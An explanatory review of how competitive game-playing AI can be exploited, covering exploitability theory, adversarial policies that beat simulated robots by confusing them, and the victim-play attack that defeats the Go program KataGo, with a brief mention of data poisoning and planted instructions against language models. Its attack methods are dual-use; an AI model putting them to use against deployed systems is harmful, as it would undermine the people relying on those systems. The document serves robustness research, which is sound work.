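# How competitive game-playing AI can be exploited, from Go programs to military simulations

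## Games, self-play and what it means to exploit a policy

Competitive game-playing AI is software that learns to win against an opponent in board games such as chess and Go, card games such as poker, video games such as StarCraft II, and simulated air combat and military wargames. The strongest of these systems beat the best human players, but they can lose badly to an opponent trained only to beat them. The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program far above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to most amateurs. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic conflict, had terms for this kind of failure long before it appeared in neural networks.

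### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

Most of these games are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each available action. The probabilities matter because in games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves, a player who always does the same thing in the same situation is easy to predict.

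A best response to a fixed policy is a policy that does as well as possible against it. When two policies are best responses to each other, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is what the first player earns on average when both sides play perfectly. An equilibrium policy secures at least its side's value against any opponent, even one that knows the policy in full. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, and its equilibrium policy plays each throw with probability one third, so no opponent can beat it on average.

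The guarantee is purely defensive. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only ties on average with someone who always throws rock, even though that person is trivial to beat.

### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the equilibrium guarantee. Write $v_i^*$ for the game value to player $i$, $\pi_i$ for that player's policy, and $b(\pi_i)$ for the best response to it. Player $i$'s shortfall is the game value minus what the policy earns against its best response, and exploitability is the average shortfall over the $n$ players:

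$$\delta_i = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)), \qquad \text{exploitability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. An opponent who always makes the same throw can expect the following.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
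| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

An opponent who mixes throws earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so no mix does better than always playing paper. The policy earns −0.1 against paper, a shortfall of 0.1 from the game value of 0. If both players use this policy, their average shortfall is also 0.1. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

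The exploiter in this example is a terrible player, because someone who always throws paper loses every game to scissors. A player can be good at beating one particular policy without being good at the game, which is how an opponent weaker than most amateurs can beat KataGo.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' values cancel when their shortfalls are added. Exploitability, the average shortfall, therefore equals the average of what the two best responses earn, and one can compute it without knowing the game value. Some papers instead report the sum of the shortfalls, called NashConv, which is twice as large in a two-player game.

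Computing an exact best response to a policy requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for large games. Timbers and colleagues put Go at roughly 10^170 decision points. The practical substitute, called approximate best response, is to train an opponent against the policy and measure how much it wins. The trained opponent may miss the true best response, so the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, and *NashPG* (2025) cautions that the bound's tightness depends on how well the training went. A successful attack therefore proves that the policy has a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it has none.

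Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden and a game ends in a win or a loss. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that resigns on the first move are equally and maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues likewise consider the attacker's computing time, partly to rule out the trivial attack of training a better Go player for longer. They look for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to some third player whom the victim beats.

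### Why self-play ought to work, and where it stops short

Self-play means training an agent on games against itself or its own earlier versions. It needs no human teacher, and the opponent is about the right strength at every stage. This matters because an agent that already wins nearly every game learns almost nothing from winning again.

Fictitious play, the classic procedure from 1951, is an idealised form of self-play that leads to an unexploitable policy. Each round computes an exact best response to the average of all the policies so far, then adds that response to the average. If the average has a weakness, the best response exploits it, and adding that response shifts the average to correct the weakness. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

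Finding an exact best response means solving a whole learning problem in every round, so practical systems take small steps against the current opponent instead. These steps can lead to a cycle in which each version beats the one before but none is better overall than the first. For example, a rock-paper-scissors learner that mostly plays rock might train against itself and switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again.

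This is non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking on a single scale fits the results. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. They call a game transitive if each agent can have a rating such that the result between any two agents is the difference between their ratings, and cyclic if each agent's losses to some opponents exactly offset its wins against others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between such agents is the sum of a transitive part, which suits self-play, and a cyclic part.

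The circling is a long-established result for games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. As Savcı recounts in *GARIP* (2026), if each player keeps adjusting its policy towards whatever currently gives it a higher payoff, the two policies orbit the equilibrium and never settle on it. Their average over the whole run does settle there, but people who train large networks keep only the last network.

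In larger games, a network encounters only a small fraction of the possible situations in training and has to generalize to the rest. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides code that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of distinguishable situations each. Two of these are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In those two games, solvers that store a separate entry for every situation reached exploitabilities of about 0.0004 and 0.0006 after 512 passes, while a neural network trained by self-play for 10 million steps was still at around 0.14 and 0.20. The gap is more than a hundredfold, even allowing for the factor of two between sums and averages. Ten million steps is a short run, and early tests suggested that longer training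 would reduce the network's exploitability further. But even fictitious play with exact best responses, which is guaranteed to approach zero exploitability in the limit, had reached only 0.10 and 0.19 after 512 rounds, so a policy that can be deployed in practice may be far from that limit.

Self-play can still work. Over 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary learning methods did at least as well as the specialised game-theoretic methods they tested, when tuned to keep the policy more random than standard software settings would. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, have since cut exploitability by more than 15% relative to tuned baselines of this sort. They also note that no general theorem guarantees that their method converges when a neural network represents the policy. One should therefore expect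 some weaknesses to remain in any large game. Wang and colleagues reason that self-play will have found and repaired most of the easy ones, but how hard the rest are to find is an open question for any given system.

### What a rating hides

The usual evidence that a game program is strong is its record against other players, summarised as an Elo rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player $i$ a number $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

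$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

so that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Only the difference between the numbers enters the formula, and a cycle therefore cannot show up in it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, observe that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, and that Elo then predicts an even contest for every pair, although paper beats rock every time.

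Cycles also occur among real Go programs. One variant of AlphaGo, the program that first beat professional players, won 70% of its games against a second variant. The second variant won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first variant. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins matches its actual total, so it makes no difference how a player's losses are spread across opponents. A program that loses one game in a hundred to every opponent gets the same rating as one that beats 99 opponents and loses every game to the hundredth, if they play the same schedule. Adding copies of an opponent that a program beats will raise the program's rating. If nobody has yet built the opponent that beats it, its record won't show the weakness.

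Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to expert play. Cycles are natural in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II among the games where players have observed them. For games like Go, Wojciech Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that play becomes more transitive as skill rises, which would make cycles a problem for beginners. The KataGo result makes that argument less reassuring, because the cycle there includes a program that beats professionals. Cycles may still be rare among strong players who are all trying to play well, but an attacker doesn't need to play well.

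### How an opponent can interfere

The simplest way to attack a game-playing policy is to join the game and play by the rules, but choose moves that make that particular victim fail. A policy trained to do this is called an adversarial policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, argue that this is the realistic threat in many settings. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed, but cannot rewrite other people's orders.

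Sometimes the attacker can directly change what the victim receives, for example by slightly altering an image or giving a false position for an enemy unit. This is called an observation perturbation, and most early research on attacking game-playing agents studied these attacks. An attacker may also block or distort the victim's actions, for instance by jamming the radio link that carries an order, so the victim can decide correctly and still fail.

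An attacker can also act much earlier, by adding chosen examples to the victim's training data to plant a weakness that can be exploited after deployment. This is called data poisoning. If the victim is a language model that reads reports and recommends actions, misleading text is enough to attack it. The model may mistake a sentence placed in a document for a fact, or follow it as though it were an instruction from its user.

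The equilibrium guarantee covers only the first of these channels. It means that no legal strategy beats the policy on average, provided the policy receives true observations and its moves take effect. A policy with zero exploitability could still lose every game to someone who falsifies its inputs.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which change to the input would do the most damage. Wang and colleagues use "gray-box access" to mean that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program has this access, and can use it to check what the victim would do in positions that have not yet arisen. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues worked under this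 restriction, but could play as many practice games as they liked. The hardest case for the attacker is transfer, which means developing an attack on one system and then trying it on another that was never available for practice.

### Why a fixed victim is easier to attack

Learning to play against an opponent who is also learning is hard, because the target keeps moving. Most attacks avoid this by holding the victim's policy fixed. Gleave and colleagues write the game as a set of states $s$ and a rule $T$ that gives the next state from the current one and both players' actions. If the victim always draws its action $a_v$ from the same policy $\pi_v$, one can fold that policy into the rule:

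$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Only the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ is left to choose, because the victim is now part of the environment, like the dealing of cards. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

Against the 40-30-30 player in rock-paper-scissors, an attacker averages 0 per play with rock, +0.1 with paper and −0.1 with scissors. An attacker who doesn't know these averages needs roughly 500 plays each of rock and paper to distinguish the gap between them from chance at the usual two standard errors. The closer a policy is to equilibrium, the longer it takes to find the best move against it and the less the attacker gains.

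It is reasonable to assume a fixed victim. As Gleave and colleagues note, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. A human champion would probably not fall for the same trick ten times in a row, but a frozen policy cannot learn from defeat, so a trick that works on it will keep working until somebody retrains it.

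### Why armed forces took an interest

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions for opposing sides, and rules, umpires or a computer determine the consequences. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study commissioned by the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes forms ranging from seminar discussions and board games to elaborate computer simulations. Armed forces use wargames to test whole force structures, examine variations on a plan, work out how to use new equipment, and decide which of several rival products to buy.

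Wins by AI in Go and StarCraft II suggested that software might do some of this work. Dstl wanted faster, cheaper or better results, and hoped that AI would discover new tactics for existing forces. Goodman and colleagues judged StarCraft II and Dota 2 to be much closer to wargames than Go is. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points. In Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations, a commercial simulation detailed enough for some professional use, a player chooses among more than ten billion combinations of orders at a time and makes around 100,000 decisions in a game. In *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, the Chinese researchers Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) treat matches between people and programs as a standard test of machine decision-making, and Chinese institutions have extended such contests to wargames.

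An exploitable policy is a problem for military users even if no enemy ever attacks it. A planner who asks an AI for new tactics may get one that works only because the simulated enemy has a weakness in its play, and officers who train against such an opponent may learn to exploit that weakness.

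## The first adversarial policies, in simulated robot contests

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained the first adversarial policies, in contests between simulated robots. Their best-known attacker plays a blocker that must stop a runner from crossing a line. It never stands up or touches the runner, yet it wins 86% of its games because the runner falls over.

### The games and the training

The contests take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. A team at OpenAI built the games and, in 2018, released policies that it had trained to play them. Gleave and colleagues used four of the games:

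- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line behind a humanoid blocker. The blocker wins if the runner fails.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a humanoid kicker and a goalkeeper, who must stay near the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright until the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

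Each robot's network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. An attacker that never touches the victim can influence it only through the positions of the attacker's own joints.

OpenAI's robots had learned in pairs by self-play, each facing randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one side as the victim and trained a new opponent from a random starting network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes a policy in small steps. The attacker had black-box access to the victim. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it was not rewarded for odd behaviour itself. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims'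 training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47%. The attacking goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground, writhing with its limbs contorted, and doesn't try to block the ball. The kicker often fails to kick and sometimes falls.

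Gleave and colleagues tested whether any opponent on the floor would upset a robot that had only ever faced standing ones. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone did not defeat those victims. In Kick and Defend, however, the untrained goalkeepers won as often as 30 to 50% of the time, so some of the adversarial goalkeeper's wins must come from the victim's bad kicking.

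The attacker couldn't use the floor trick in sumo, because a wrestler that falls loses. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two humanoid victims, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule in the attacker's favor. If a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, they counted the game as a loss for that wrestler, whereas OpenAI had scored it as a draw.

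### Blindfolding the runner

To find out how the attacking blocker wins, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. They replaced the numbers that gave the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left the runner's network unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
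| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner cannot see its opponent, it does much worse against a normal blocker but almost always beats the attacker, to which it otherwise loses heavily. A robot lying on the floor is the same physical obstacle whether or not the runner can see it, so the attack must work through the runner's observations.

The table also contains a cycle. The normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the attacker, which beats the normal runner, which beats the normal blocker (though only 53 to 47). Gleave and colleagues had not expected this in games that look like contests of skill, where a professional reliably beats an amateur. In the theory of ideal decision-making, extra information never hurts because one can always ignore it, yet the runner does better against the attacker when blindfolded. Its network has fixed weights and no way to ignore a misleading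 opponent.

A second line of evidence comes from the victim network's activations, the internal signals it computes when choosing an action. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations against a normal opponent, then measured how probable its activations against other opponents were under that model. Its activations against the attacker were the least probable. This supports the idea that the attacker puts the victim in unfamiliar situations, but it explains less than the blindfold test does, because the random opponent produced activations nearly as improbable and still lost almost every game of You Shall Not Pass.

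Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI research podcast AXRP, asked Gleave what goes wrong inside the victim. Gleave's best guess was that self-play teaches the robots to react to useful cues. For example, if the way a goalkeeper faces predicts where it will dive, a kicker may learn to step the other way. A goalkeeper could exaggerate this cue by twisting its body so far that the kicker loses its balance when it reacts.

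### Why more joints may help the attacker

If the attack works through the victim's view of the attacker's body, an attacker with more joints should have more ways to influence the victim. Sumo allowed a test, because 24 numbers describe the humanoid's joint positions and only 15 describe the ant's. The attacker won far less often with ants. But Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are also harder to knock over, because they have four legs and a low centre of mass, whereas a humanoid has to balance constantly. Filan suggested pitting an ant attacker against a humanoid victim, which would help to separate the two explanations.

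A later paper, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), avoided the problem of balance by using Simple Push, a game in which two agents move around a plane with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the target, and the aggressor tries to get closer to it than the defender does. The attack found no adversarial policy in this game. It succeeded after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each agent could send the other any of 50 symbols, even though the symbols had no effect on the movement or the scoring.

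However, the attack worked mainly when the attacker played the defender. Attackers in that role earned almost twice what the self-play defender had earned, while those playing the aggressor gained little even after training for twice as long as their victims. Czempin and Gleave suspect that this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to work out which landmark is the target. If so, the attack's success depends less on how many signals the attacker can send than on how much the victim relies on them.

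### Stronger attackers

The 86% win rate is for the best of five attackers, each trained from a different random start. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack from eight random starts and got an average win rate just above 50%, hardly better than the normal blocker's. A real attacker can train several policies and keep the best, so 86% is still a fair measure of the danger, but the average shows that a single training run will often produce a weak attacker.

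Wu and colleagues set out to make the search more reliable. The original attacker learns only from winning and losing, and they added a reward for disturbing the victim's behaviour. Let $o_v$ and $a_v$ be the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, and let $\hat{o}_v$ and $\hat{a}_v$ be what they would become if the attacker moved differently. The extra reward is

$$\|\hat{a}_v - a_v\| - \|\hat{o}_v - o_v\|$$

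which is large when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does. The method gives this term more weight at moments when the victim's network is responding strongly to the attacker's body. Since the attacker cannot inspect that network, it trains a copy from recorded play, along with a second network that predicts the victim's next observation. The attacker must therefore have access to the victim's observations as well as its actions.

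In You Shall Not Pass, the attackers' average win rate rose to about 60%, and they reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulation of the table-tennis game Pong, the win rate rose from 90% to 100%. When Wu and colleagues set the weights from random estimates of the victim's attention, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 40%, which shows that the timing matters.

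Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to design the attacker's reward. Given a description of the game and its variables, GPT-4o wrote four candidate reward functions. After a short training run with each, it chose the best from the training statistics and used it as the starting point for four more. Four rounds of this process were enough. A second stage searched for critical states, the moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most harm, and gave the attacker extra reward for disturbing the victim at those moments. The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded.

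| Environment | Original win-or-lose reward | GPT-4o's reward | GPT-4o's reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Driving: merging | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Driving: leaving the highway | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Driving: cutting in | 27% | 51% | 54% |

The 51% for the original attack on You Shall Not Pass agrees with what Wu and colleagues found. Most of the improvement comes from the new reward, but some of it may be better play rather than better exploitation. The reward GPT-4o wrote for sumo favors staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which are all part of wrestling well. A blindfold test would help show how much of the gain comes from confusing the victim.

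### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this for the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the attacker no longer played well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, although the normal blocker then won 57% of games, about ten points more than before the extra training.

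Gleave and colleagues then ran the attack again on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful, since retraining seemed to have stopped attacks that rely on confusion alone. They tried only one round of retraining. Researchers working on Go later tested whether many rounds would make a policy safe.

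Wu and colleagues saw the same forgetting. Their retrained victims beat the attacker in more than 95% of games but won only 16% against a normal opponent in You Shall Not Pass and 41% in Pong. They had retrained the victims only on games against the attacker, and they suspected that adding games against normal opponents would preserve ordinary skill. The mixed training by Gleave and colleagues suggests that this partly works.

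Czempin and Gleave tried a broader defence, training a victim against a population of opponents from the start. In Laser Tag, a simple game in which two agents shoot beams at each other on a grid, attackers generally needed more training to beat such a victim than to beat one trained by self-play. However, training against 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps.

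### Bystanders and partners

The attackers described so far have all been the victim's opponents. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a bystander could do the same damage. Their attackers were neutral units in small StarCraft II battles and extra cars in a driving simulator. These attackers did not know the victims' reward and saw only part of the game's state. They were rewarded for harming the victims and delaying their task. A network with memory used their partial view to estimate how much each step had contributed to the final outcome.

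The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two teams of eight marines and from 96% to zero in a battle with mixed units. The victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. Confusion, obstruction or both could have caused these drops, since a neutral marine can stand in the way and a neutral car can brake.

Road users normally cooperate, and even the best possible driver cannot always avoid someone determined to cause a crash. A high success rate in the driving experiments, including those of Jiang and colleagues, therefore does not prove that the victim has a flaw that better training could remove. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason. Czempin and Gleave describe one way around the problem, from a 2021 study of autonomous driving by Kuutti and others. The adversarial cars in that study could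 cause only collisions that the victim could have prevented, and they still exposed weaknesses.

The difficulty is worse in fully cooperative games, where both players share one score. An attacker can ruin the victim's result by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the victim because no policy could do well with such a partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. Their remedy is to admit only attackers that would be ideal partners for somebody. Writing $U_v$ for the victim's expected score and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ for the set of best responses to a policy $\pi'$, the attacker solves

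$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_v(\pi_v, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because the attacker that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim.

Rational Policy Gradient, the training method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, enforces the condition with an extra agent, called a manipulator, that is used only during training. The attacker trains almost entirely to score well with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator calculates how the attacker will learn from their games and adjusts its own play so that the attacker learns habits that conflict with the victim's.

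Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the attacker. The victim had learned to move around its partner clockwise, and the attacker went anticlockwise, which would work well with a partner that did the same. The method doesn't always find such a weakness. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play victim still scored 0.96, compared with 0.98 in training. A variant of the method cut the score to 0.16 by searching for behaviour that a different partner could handle but the victim could not.

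### Were the victims simply weak?

None of the robots was an expert by human standards. Gleave told Filan that the kickers were good but "not about to win the World Cup". The evidence from You Shall Not Pass also comes from a single runner, which beat its normal opponent only slightly more than half the time. The attackers may therefore have found only the weaknesses of mediocre players.

The blindfold test answers this objection well for the runner. With the same weights, the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time once it could no longer see its opponent, so it already had the skill to get past a robot on the floor. It also won almost every game against the random and lifeless blockers. Gleave added that the OpenAI team had tested one of its robots with random shoves, and that it withstood them well. The objection is stronger for the kickers, which missed open goals, and for the two wrestlers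 that coped better with the attacker than with the best normal opponents.

More self-play of the same kind might not have exposed the runner's weakness, however long it continued. Gleave told Filan that when the researchers kept training normal opponents against the frozen victims, the opponents improved no further, even though attackers that started from random networks could win far more often. The victim and its training partner had reached a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain from small changes to its play but a very different opponent could still win.

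The robot contests did not establish whether a superhuman policy would fail in the same way. Gleave expected that it would if it were a neural network acting alone, but thought that a program like AlphaGo, which also searches several moves ahead, would be much harder to beat, because the attacker would have to fool it even after it had examined the consequences of a bad move.

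## The attack on the Go program KataGo

Gleave tested his prediction about search in 2022, when he, Tony Wang, Kellin Pelrine and others attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The project grew out of a board position that their colleague Michael Dennis had constructed by hand. Black can always win from this position by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, a rule simple enough for a beginner. But when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. Nobody could count on reaching such a position in a real game, so Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that would start from an empty board and use only legal moves to bring about positions that KataGo misjudges.

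### Enough Go to follow the attack

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

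A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. Programs need scoring rules that don't require agreement. Under KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, a player scores one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their colour. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player. The rules remove dead stones only where no sequence of moves could capture the group surrounding them. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second.

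### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. As he explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates each player's chance of winning.

KataGo can play from the policy head alone, but it normally adds a tree search. The search repeatedly walks down the tree of possible continuations, adds one new position and evaluates it with the network. Each of these steps is a visit. At a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the walk continues to whichever next position $c$ has the highest value of

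$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far from $c$ onwards, $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions examined in each branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been examined little. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

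Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $S(x)$ is 101. A move with a policy probability of 50% and 49 visits gets a bonus of 0.1, while an unvisited move with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.01. A good move that the policy head underrates may therefore go unvisited for a long time. The search also uses the value head to evaluate the positions where it stops, so it can correct a misjudgement only by reaching later positions that the value head evaluates correctly.

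KataGo learns by playing against itself with this search. Training adjusts the policy head to match the moves the search selects and the value head to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next round of searching stronger.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the main network they attacked plays like one of Europe's top 100 players. With search, they estimate that it surpasses every human from about 128 visits per move and is more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512. These estimates combine results between different programs and assume that the rating gaps add up, an assumption that non-transitivity undermines. Still, KataGo is almost certainly superhuman in ordinary play. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo later overtook it.

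### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo trains by self-play, in which a network learns from both sides of its games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a variant they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since it doesn't need to imitate the victim.

The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the main victim's, and needs about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position. It started from random weights because the gray-box rules didn't allow copying KataGo's. Starting afresh also made the adversary more likely to find odd weaknesses than to become a better Go player. A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, but it can still learn from those losses because KataGo's training method also teaches it to predict details such as who will own each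 point at the end of the game.

An ordinary search would be misleading here, because it assumes that the opponent thinks as the searcher does. The team's adversarial tree search keeps the usual rule for the adversary's turns. At the victim's turns, it gives the position to KataGo's network and draws a move from the policy head's probabilities $\pi^v$:

$$c \sim \pi^v(\cdot \mid x)$$

The adversary can therefore look for moves that are bad against a strong player but good against KataGo's likely reply. The standard version predicts how KataGo would play without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A second version runs KataGo's full search each time it needs to predict KataGo's reply. This is far more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the team used it mainly for analysis.

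The third ingredient is a curriculum. KataGo's whole training history is public, so the adversary could start against a weak early version and move to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. For the main attack, the adversary played 11 versions of the network without search, then played the last version with search increasing in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits. It needed a 75% win rate to advance each time.

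### Winning by passing

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% as much as training KataGo, which took at least 15,881.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, apart from a few scattered stones that a human would consider dead. It then passes, and if KataGo passes too, the game ends with those stones still on the board. The empty points around them touch both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary wins with its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo placed its last stone, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and the network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

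Some Go players objected that the attack didn't reveal a real weakness because it works only under computer scoring, as Tseng (2023) recounts in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The objection is fair if the question is whether KataGo understands Go as people play it. But KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on most, and Wang and colleagues had set it up for those rules by switching off the options that make it end games as people do.

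A better reason to discount the attack is that KataGo can defend against it with a little search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with its standard search and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with exact simulation.

The team then wrote a rule into KataGo that forbids it to pass while it has any legal move outside completely secure territory. The adversary lost every game against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 46% of its games against the original at 2,048 visits each. But it created a new weakness in standoffs between two groups where whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs and beat the patched program consistently,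 but it lost to the unpatched one.

### Circular groups

The patch was meant to keep the adversary from learning only the passing trick, and it worked surprisingly well, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A new adversary, trained from scratch against patched victims, found the cyclic attack, which also works against KataGo with deep search. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The victim's searches used most of that compute, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo.

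The adversary itself used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | No | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91% and from about 58 to 84%, so the drop between one million and ten million visits may be due to chance. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to reach ten million visits, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Still, the adversary won most of the games at ten million visits, a search that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

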